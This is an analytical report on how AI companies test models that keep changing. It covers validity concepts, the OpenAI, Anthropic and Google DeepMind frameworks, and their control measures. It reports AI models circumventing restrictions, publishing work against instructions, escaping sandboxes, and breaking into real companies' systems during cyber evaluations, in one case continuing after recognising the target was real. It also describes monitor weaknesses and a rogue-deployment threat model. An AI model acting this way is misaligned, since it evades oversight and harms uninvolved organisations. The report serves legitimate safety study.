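# Laboratory Tests and Field Use of AI Models That Keep Changing

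## What makes a test a laboratory test

AI companies test their models before release and decide whether to release them largely by the results. (A model here is a large trained neural network, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.) This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and another on how well its safeguards work, according to the company's 2025 notice *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal committee reviews both reports and advises the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the rules, requires the company to hold back any model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the resulting risks.

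This procedure works best if testing comes first and use comes afterwards, with the same model in both. That is a poor description of AI models in 2026. Staff work with a model while their colleagues are still testing it. The company lets in outside users group by group and changes the model while people are using it, and customers then train it further for purposes of their own. Does "controlled experiment" still mean anything definite under those conditions? That depends on what a laboratory test was in the first place, and the phrase turns out to cover four separate things:

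- *Controlled comparison.* The groups differ, on average, only in the thing under test, usually because chance assigned them.
- *Fixed version.* The model stays the same throughout the test and is the one that people later use.
- *Chosen conditions.* The tester sets the inputs, the tools and the surroundings, instead of leaving them to ordinary use.
- *Containment.* The effects of the test stay inside it and reach no outsider.

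A test can easily have some of these four features without the others. An online shop that shows a new checkout page to a random half of its visitors has a controlled comparison but no containment, because the purchases are real. A company that runs one frozen model through a list of exam questions on a sealed computer has every feature except a comparison, because it has nothing to compare the score with. A test against a threshold, like the one in OpenAI's capability reports, can take this second form and still be useful. This report uses the four features to assess the seven cases below, all from 2025 and 2026.

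### Internal and external validity

Campbell and Stanley (1963) wrote the classic account of internal and external validity, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, for researchers on teaching. Internal validity is how far a study's result is due to the treatment it varied. External validity is how far the result holds outside the study. They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. They thought no study could ever establish external validity completely, for the same reason that no amount of past evidence settles what will happen next. They also warned that the two often conflict, because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

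Their list of threats to internal validity has eight entries, and several apply well to AI testing. "History" means events, other than the treatment, that occur between one measurement and the next. "Instrumentation" means changes in the measuring device or in the people who do the scoring. If a second AI model marks the answers, an update to that model is an instrumentation change.

Researchers usually handle history with a control group, which works as long as the event affects both groups. A school holiday lowers test scores in both, so the difference between them remains. But an update to an AI tutor affects only the pupils who have the tutor, so no control group can cancel out its effect.

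Controlled comparison mostly helps internal validity. A fixed version helps both internal and external validity, because the model must stay the same during the study for the result to mean something, and afterwards for the result to apply. Chosen conditions tend to help internal validity but weaken external validity. Containment protects people outside the test, but it often makes the test less realistic, because a model cut off from the internet is not quite the model that customers will use.

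### Control without a laboratory

Economists have argued for two decades that these features need not come together in a laboratory or disappear together outside it. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, objected to treating field experiments as merely less controlled versions of laboratory ones and sorted experiments into four types. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, restates the scheme in terms of who takes part, in what setting, and whether they know someone is studying them.

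| Type | Who takes part | Setting | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | Whoever is convenient, typically students | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the market in question, such as professional bidders | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Framed field experiment | People from the market in question | Real tasks and real stakes | Yes |
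| Natural field experiment | People from the market in question | Their everyday activities | No |

In all four types, the researcher controls who receives the treatment. List defines an experiment by that control, wherever it takes place. So researchers could already separate controlled comparison from location before there were chatbots to test.

The rest of the table matters because each difference from ordinary life can shift the result. List takes as his reference point the average effect in the real market, among people who do not know about the study, and writes the laboratory's departure from it as a sum:

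effect in the laboratory − effect in the market = Δ(population) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The last term is included because people who know about a study can decline to join it, and those who expect to gain are more likely to accept. A laboratory experiment has all four terms. Artefactual experiments lack the population term, framed experiments also lack the environment term, and natural field experiments have none of the four.

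These shifts can be large. In the dictator game, a standard laboratory exercise, one person receives some money and decides how much to pass to a stranger. About 60 to 80% of players pass something. List recounts a version in which players first earned the money and then acted in full anonymity, and over 95% gave nothing. The usual version is a sound experiment, but its results alone would give a misleading idea of human generosity.

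An AI model can be the treatment in such a study, as in a trial of an AI tutor where the pupils are the subjects. It can also be the subject, as in a test for dangerous capabilities. In that case, List's awareness term has a counterpart in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

List still sees value in laboratory experiments, for a reason that bears directly on models that change. A randomised experiment gives a trustworthy estimate only if four conditions hold. Chance must decide who gets the treatment. Subjects must receive what the researcher assigned them. The researcher must be able to measure everyone's outcome. And there must be a single, well-defined version of the treatment, with no subject's result depending on what the others received. An experimenter can enforce all four in a laboratory, but in a natural field experiment she can enforce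 only the randomisation and must hope or show that the other three conditions hold in the market.

List gives examples of how each of the other three can fail in a market. Workers assigned a new schedule may trade shifts, and people who are sent a marketing letter may never open it. People who would have done badly may drop out of the data. Customers compare prices and drivers share information, so one person's treatment affects another's result. An AI model may also change during a study, whereas a marketing letter keeps the same wording throughout.

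Even a perfect natural field experiment does not settle external validity. List imagines a retailer who has measured an effect on customers in Atlanta in 2026 and a policymaker who wants to know about Phoenix in 2030. Applying the Atlanta result to Phoenix takes further argument. When a model's maker revises it every few weeks, a result may not carry over to the next version even among the same customers in Atlanta.

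### Pasteur's farm

A famous early field trial took place in 1881 at Pouilly-le-Fort, a village south of Paris, where Louis Pasteur publicly tested his anthrax vaccine with newspaper reporters watching. Twenty-five sheep received the vaccine, another twenty-five served as controls, and all fifty then received a lethal dose of anthrax (Levitt and List 2008, *Field Experiments in Economics*). Two days later every control was dead and every vaccinated sheep was alive.

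The sociologist Bruno Latour argues in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (1999) that Pasteur could bring his vaccine to the farm "only by extending the laboratory itself". He thinks it is backwards to read this as a laboratory finding that proved itself in the outside world.

Pasteur first set up a makeshift laboratory on a farm and learned how the disease behaved there. He took the bacillus back to Paris, grew it free of competing organisms, and learned to weaken and strengthen it at will. By the time the press assembled, his team had rehearsed the result many times. They had also negotiated the conditions of the trial with the farmers' representatives, including the number of inoculations and the choice of umpire. In the respects that mattered, the farm had become a laboratory, and Latour compares scientific facts to trains, which run only on rails.

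He extends the point to the vaccine's later use on other farms, where it worked as long as people kept to a short list of laboratory habits: cleanliness, proper storage, correct injection, timing and record-keeping. When others changed the method, it failed, and Pasteur got into bitter disputes, notably with the Italians. He always responded by checking whether they had followed his laboratory's prescriptions.

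If every success shows that laboratory conditions were extended far enough, and every failure shows that they were not, then no outcome could count against the theory. The useful version is more modest and avoids this objection. It holds that a test result depends on conditions that later users have to reproduce, so it is worth knowing what those conditions are. For the vaccine there were only a few, and a farmer could meet them.

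Pasteur was careful never to explain how he had prepared the vaccine used in the public trial at Pouilly-le-Fort, according to *Scrutiny or public spectacle?*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi. His laboratory had inactivated it chemically, an approach that a rival, Toussaint, had tried with inconsistent results and that Pasteur's collaborator Charles Chamberland made reliable. The public saw a convincing comparison without knowing how the vaccine was made. Farmers who wanted the same result had to order flasks from Pasteur's laboratory and trust that the contents matched what had been tested. People who use an AI model over the internet are in much the same position, because they know the product's name but only the company knows which version they are using.

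### How an update spoils an average

Statisticians have a precise way to say what goes wrong when the contents change. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in the chapter *Causality*, set it out with headaches. Let Y(1) be the state of a person's headache an hour after taking an aspirin, and Y(0) its state at that same moment had the person not taken one. These are the potential outcomes, and the effect of the aspirin on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because the person either took the tablet or did not. What researchers can estimate is the average over many people:

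average effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Studies estimate a treatment's effect by comparing people who got it with people who did not, but the comparison can be misleading depending on how people ended up in each group. Imbens and Rubin give a made-up example of four patients who would live 1, 6, 1 and 8 more years on a drug, and 7, 5, 5 and 7 more years after surgery. On average, surgery is better by two years (6 against 4). But if a doctor gives each patient the treatment that works better for that patient, the two who have surgery live 7 and 5 more years, the two on the drug live 6 and 8, and surgery looks a year worse. Random assignment guards against this because it does not depend on who would benefit from which treatment.

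Randomisation does not guard against two other problems, which researchers must either assume are absent or design around. First, subjects may influence each other, which is why agricultural researchers leave unfertilised "guard rows" between plots. In a trial of an AI tool, a colleague with access may quietly help one without. Second, the treatment may come in several versions under one label. Imbens and Rubin imagine two tablets both marked "aspirin", one fresh and one too old to work properly. Y(1) then depends on which tablet a subject takes.

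Here is what that does to a study of an AI model. Suppose researchers randomly give half of their subjects access to the model, and spread the work evenly over the length of the study. For the first 60% of the time, the model raises the subjects' scores by 10 points compared with the control group. Then the company updates it, and for the remaining 40% the subjects with the model score 5 points *below* the control group. The researchers pool everything and find

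0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = +4

The researchers report that the model raises scores by 4 points, but no version of the model did that. The version still in use at the end of the study, which is the one a reader would get, does harm.

Nothing was wrong with the random assignment, and the arithmetic is correct. The trouble is that the +4 depends on the date of the update. If the original version runs for a share *p* of the study, the pooled result is 15*p* − 5. With the update a fifth of the way through, the researchers would have reported −2, and with the update at one third, exactly zero. The same two versions could thus yield a benefit, a harm or no effect, according to the company's release calendar. (This is a different fault from checking the data repeatedly and stopping when they look good, which can mislead even when the treatment never changes.)

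Imbens and Rubin mention two ways to handle a treatment that comes in more than one version. One is to redefine the treatment as a random draw from the available tablets, so that the average describes what happens to a person who takes a tablet from a mixed bottle. That could suit a company that permanently serves two versions of a model side by side. It does not suit an update, because the old version is gone and no future user will be randomly given one of the two.

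The other way is to count the versions as separate treatments. In the example, the researchers would compare the groups before the update and again after it, and recover +10 and −5. This is clearly better, but they have to know that an update happened and when. The later figure also rests on only 40% of the data, so its margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as the pooled figure's. And if the same people worked through both periods, habits they picked up from the old version may affect their results with the new one.

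### The stages of a model's life

How often a tester runs into this depends on the model's stage of development. Companies no longer test only just before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 allows risk assessment during development and after deployment as well, and the assessment draws on evaluations, post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model. Because the model keeps changing, engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A checkpoint does not change, so testers can put the same questions to it a year later. But the company may well continue training after saving it, so customers may get a different version from the one that passed the test.

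Internal deployment comes next, often while tests are still running. The company's own staff use the model for work they need done, so testers no longer set the conditions. Containment is also weaker, because the model can damage the company's actual code, and the harm may spread outside the company.

External deployment, meaning access for people outside the company, is often a staged release to successively larger or less restricted groups. A staged release is usually not an experiment, though it looks like one. Unless the company randomizes the order of access, the early users are people it trusts or people who were keen to apply, and they differ from later users in many ways.

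After release, the developer may update the model but keep the same product name, so users cannot tell from the name that the model has changed. Customers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's own legal documents or customer emails. The developer cannot have tested the resulting version before release, because it did not exist yet.

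## Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

The stages of a model's development and use overlap, so each company has to decide where testing ends and use begins. That decision determines which safety checks the company must finish before giving each group of people access. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini) have all put their decisions in writing, and all three now count at least some of their own staff's work with a model as deployment. They differ over how much of that work counts, whether anyone has to approve it beforehand, and what would make them stop training a model that nobody is using yet.

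### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the most explicit scheme, with three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the document. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test reports, may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

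OpenAI uses four kinds of protection. It trains the model to behave as its developers intend (alignment), limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does so that people can step in. How much it relies on each depends on the stage.

In research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most capable models behind three barriers. A sandbox (a restricted computing environment) limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the training job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. As an ongoing test, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break through these barriers.

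日本時事新聞 reports three reasons for guarding a model more tightly in the laboratory than in public. First, a research model has not yet had the safety training and reviews that come before release. Second, researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents, meaning copies of a model that act on their own, work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

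Internal deployment begins when employees use the model outside that containment, for instance in a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk because the model's mistakes now directly affect the systems the company uses to build its products. Containment offers less protection at this stage, so safety depends more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content).

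Before this step, testers look for specific failures, such as the model getting round security restrictions. They also re-create past work sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. They measure how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down.

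External deployment brings many more users, some of whom will try to do harm. At this stage OpenAI runs more evaluations and publishes the results in a "system card". For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and goes back over the alarms its monitors raised during staff use. After release, it adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

The middle stage, internal deployment, is therefore both a use and a test, because employees work with the model while the company studies its behaviour to inform decisions about release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring internal deployment as a method of measurement, alongside fixed sets of test questions.

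### How much staff use counts

Google DeepMind classifies internal deployments by purpose. The glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines an internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees. A deployment is "high-risk" if its purpose, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research, could enable a severe threat.

Google DeepMind's review requirements depend on the danger a model poses. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a severe cyberattack, the company must judge its safeguards adequate before external deployment, but not before internal deployment. Google DeepMind reasons that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of a malicious employee. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, or might be able to undermine human control, the company must also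 approve the remaining risk before any high-risk internal deployment. This division is sensible because a model could sabotage research from inside the company without a malicious user.

The line between test and use therefore does not depend on whether the model stays inside the company. A small private release to trusted outside testers can go ahead without a full capability assessment if the responsible body accepts the risk, while a sensitive use by Google's own engineers may face a stricter review. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described extending its reviews to staff use in terms of size, referring to "large-scale internal deployments". The 2026 definition depends on what employees do with the model. This seems better, since a handful of engineers could give a model control of a security system.

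However, staff could begin sensitive work with a new model before Google DeepMind knows whether that use needs a review. The review of high-risk internal use applies to models that have reached one of the thresholds, which the company determines by assessing them. But the only fixed deadline for a new model's full capability assessment is its first external deployment. Google DeepMind also says it assesses models "as appropriate" during development, which allows it to test before the sensitive work begins but doesn't require it to.

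Outsiders cannot easily check how it uses that freedom. The framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is generally favourable, but it calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

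Anthropic relies more on publishing reports than on checks that models must pass. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model whose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

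These reports cover more than the system card that comes with each release. The first, from February 2026, examines Anthropic's safeguards and security as well as the model, according to its introduction. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that competitors already create, the board and the trust must approve it themselves.

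When an unusually risky internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model is already in internal use, so the public learns about it after staff have started using it. In its next Risk Report, the company must also discuss whether the decision still appears reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy lists no tests that a model must pass before employees may use it.

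This arrangement has an advantage over a private gate. Outsiders can't tell whether a private gate is strict or a formality, while a published analysis can embarrass the company that wrote it. But publication cannot undo damage, and a model doing autonomous research can do a lot of work in 30 days.

### What can stop training

A rule about deployment does not cover a model that is dangerous while still in training. OpenAI addressed this in April 2025 by setting a second threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, "Critical", above the "High" one that holds back a release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI was to halt further development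 until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough at that level.

The framework already put some limits on staff use. It required safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cyber capability could be deployed internally on a large scale. One concern was that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could weaken the company's control over every other risk.

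On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The same day, the company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest model planned for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

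A critic could fairly say that a rule is weak if its author can rewrite it just as it starts to apply. In OpenAI's defence, the 2025 text plainly left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later, and the company had said in a 2025 survey that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Still, the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards, which OpenAI itself decides.

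An accident can also stop training. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a training task exploited a network misconfiguration and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

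The company now has a central "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The company's systems now also stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which may be a more useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on a person's decision.

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, which would require developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For training, that use would be the next stretch of training. Aviation and nuclear power use safety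 cases, but OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on its competitors. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

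Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies pause, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. That could well be true. But neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the race people worry about most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

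The thresholds are also getting harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Google DeepMind attaches the fewest conditions to training. Its safeguard reviews do not apply to further development, but it does require security to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft and tampering. Google DeepMind may decide that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

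| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which staff use gets special attention? | Any use outside the contained research setting | Use of models much riskier than those already analysed in public | Uses that could enable a severe threat |
| What comes before it? | A safety review of model and safeguards | Approval by the Responsible Scaling Officer where relevant, with no listed tests | Approval of the remaining risk, if the model has reached a research or misalignment threshold |
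| What can stop training? | "Critical" capability without suitable safeguards, or a breach of containment | Promises to delay that depend on competitors, or the company's own discretion | Inadequate security for the model's weights |

### Whether outside testers come before the staff

Outside testers can check a company's own judgement, but they may start after its employees have been using the model for some time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether they finished external safety tests before broad internal deployment. In the July round, its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) record one company that finished them only afterwards. Another answered "partial". Before giving staff broad access, it had completed the outside evaluations of cyberattack skills, scheming (secretly working against its developers) and situational awareness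 (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), but not all the others.

Another round covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute received three answers, one each of "before", "after" and "partial". The "before" answer was the only one in either round to report that all external tests came first.

The institute also asked what safety testing each company required for broad internal deployment. One had no formal requirements. One said it put equal effort into managing the risks of internal and external deployment. OpenAI pointed to its Critical threshold and said that none of its models had reached it. These answers are self-reported and predate the current frameworks, but they differ widely. One company would call an outside test "pre-deployment" even if staff had already used the model for months, while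 another would call it post-deployment. A reader who sees "pre-deployment" in a system card therefore needs to know which deployment the company means.

OpenAI's November 2026 scheme ties outside testing of its most capable models to their public release. The scheme doesn't prevent earlier tests, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, describes assessors working inside the company. But OpenAI's staff may still be the first to find out what a new model does with a real task.

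### The long-running model

This happened with a model described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. It was good at this, and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI then gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

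The model began to fail in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around. In some cases each step looked acceptable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was working toward something its user would not have approved. Safety controls that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to catching this.

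OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, since forgetting them had contributed to the failures. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

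OpenAI then re-created a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay was closer to a controlled comparison than ordinary use is, because it tested the new safeguards in the same situations as before. But the match was only rough. OpenAI notes that chance plays a part in what the model does and that the re-created surroundings were imperfect, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. The set of replayed cases was also small, and it came from the failures that had guided the redesign. A good result therefore means that the company would probably catch those failures if they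 happened again. It gives much weaker evidence about unseen failures, which were the original problem.

The quiet weeks afterwards are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls, so no one can tell which change was responsible. OpenAI also relied partly on the new monitor to learn what went wrong, so any problems the monitor missed would make the record look better. And OpenAI kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions, so staff were soon working under safeguards slightly different from those in the replay.

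### Is staff use a test or a release?

OpenAI took this episode as a general argument for what it calls iterative deployment. It argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never quite match real ones. It therefore says a company should test first, then release the model to a few closely monitored users, pause when something goes wrong, turn the failures into new tests, and only then widen access.

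The case is good evidence that the evaluations missed important failures, that limited use revealed them, and that OpenAI was able to stop. It is weaker evidence that only deployment could have found them. The existing evaluations suited models that worked for short periods, and this model worked for long ones. Longer evaluations in a sealed environment might have exposed much of the same behaviour. One of OpenAI's main examples came from an internal evaluation, not from ordinary office work. OpenAI's own remedy, evaluations that match the length of real sessions, also suggests that longer tests could have helped.

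OpenAI's staff also differ from users in the market in what List calls population and awareness. They know a great deal about software, and they know that the model is experimental. They are well placed to notice when a coding agent oversteps its instructions, but they are less likely to ask for what a worried patient or a fourteen-year-old would.

The more serious objection is that staff use with live access is already exposure in the field. A model connected to the internet and to the company's code can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. During the evaluation just mentioned, the long-running model published some of its work against its instructions, and outsiders saw and used it before OpenAI withdrew it. The work was harmless, even helpful, but containment had still failed. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a far more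 serious escape from a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI disclosed later that month.

The advocacy group Secure AI Now presses this objection furthest. Its *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that companies deploy their most capable models internally first, often months before public release, and give them broad permissions to work on the research that will produce the next generation. It concludes that the largest near-term risks may come from inside the companies rather than from public release. If so, it is a mistake to treat staff use as a cautious preliminary step.

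Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a certain failure occurs once in every 10,000 sessions. A test of 300 sessions has about a 3% chance of seeing it even once. Staff who run 20,000 sessions have about an 86% chance, so OpenAI is right that use finds things that tests miss. But when staff use finds the failure, it has already happened on live systems. If the monitor catches each occurrence with probability *q*, and the company pauses at the first one it catches, then

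average number of failures before the pause, counting the one caught = 1/*q*

If a monitor catches half of all failures, the company will have had two on average by the time it catches one, or ten if the monitor catches only a tenth. These averages assume that failures are independent, which is optimistic because a model that has learned to get past a monitor once can probably do it again. Whether iterative deployment is prudent therefore depends on how bad one failure would be and how reliably someone would notice it.

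METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some outside evidence on the second point. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. According to Secure AI Now, the Frontier Risk Report also found that the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour had exploitable weaknesses.

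This finding is central to the argument for iterative deployment, because a company can limit a release only if it knows where the model is running. However, the finding concerns what the agents could plausibly have done, and METR did not conclude that they could take over. It also predates some of OpenAI's safeguards, which now include monitoring all internal use in which the model has tools.

Iterative deployment makes sense for failures that people can notice and repair, such as a coding agent giving itself wider permissions than a task requires, but little sense for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time. For the most extreme case, models with Critical capability, OpenAI's rules already require safeguards during development, before any employee uses the model for ordinary work. The hard cases are models below that threshold that can do serious damage but that their developer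 has judged safe enough for staff to try.

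## Cyber evaluations that reached real companies, and the EU's research exemption

Tests of hacking ability need containment more than most tests do, because the tester instructs the model to break into computers. In 2026 three leading companies admitted that such tests had reached computers outside the test. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Google disclosed on September 18 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

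Anthropic's July 30 disclosure is the most useful of the three for working out what a test is, because the company's models did not have to break out of their test environment. The environment had a live internet connection that nobody at the company knew about.

### The open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns "capture-the-flag" challenges, a common exercise in computer security. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network and tells the model to break in and fetch it. The story around the task is made up. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment for these evaluations. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet because of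 a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It began reading old transcripts on July 23, found signs of trouble and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, a different organisation each time. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed anything either.

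Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is hard to use as a measure of risk. In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its fictional target. A more useful figure would be the share of runs with both a faulty target and an open connection that went wrong. That share could be far higher, but Anthropic gives only the total for all runs.

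### What the models took the setting to be

Each incident involved a different model, and the three models dealt differently with signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it entered the real company's systems, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, which was the most serious harm Anthropic found. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

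Early on, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that if it was on the real internet, its next step would be a real attack, which would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. (A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so the true date can look invented.) When outside machines reacted to its actions, the model took them for scripted actors. Within about an hour its actions had affected 15 real systems, and it went on to enter the infrastructure of a security company that it had not known existed.

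The third and newest was an internal research model. It too treated the machines it reached as simulated, and so it entered one company's system. Later in the run it detected that the machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, identified the target as real, and stopped without being told to.

In these runs, the models believed they were in a test when they were not, and did things that would have been acceptable only in a test. They had good reason to believe this, because their instructions contained a false statement. Researchers who study evaluation awareness usually have the opposite worry, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed what the models did, so these runs are weak evidence of how they would treat a company they knew from the start to be real.

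Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to a failure of operations and of the harness (the software that sets up and runs a test) than a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 took the real company to be part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

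Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident and that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and two of the three appear in only one run each. Testers could check whether newer models behave better by putting all three through the same scenario many times in a properly sealed copy.

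Anthropic called these runs tests, and in some respects they were, since the company set the task, chose the model and recorded everything the model did. But it had not really chosen the environment, which included the whole internet, and the runs had effects outside the test. The lack of containment mattered more than it would have for a finished product, because Anthropic runs these evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring it adds for the public, to measure the model's full ability. It believes those safeguards would have blocked what happened. As a result, three organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test were exposed to a less restricted version of Claude than ordinary customers use.

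Anthropic now wants to hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. It is also expanding its transcript monitoring and its checks on outside vendors, and has been discussing an independent review with METR. It says the field still has to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the danger.

### Article 2(8)

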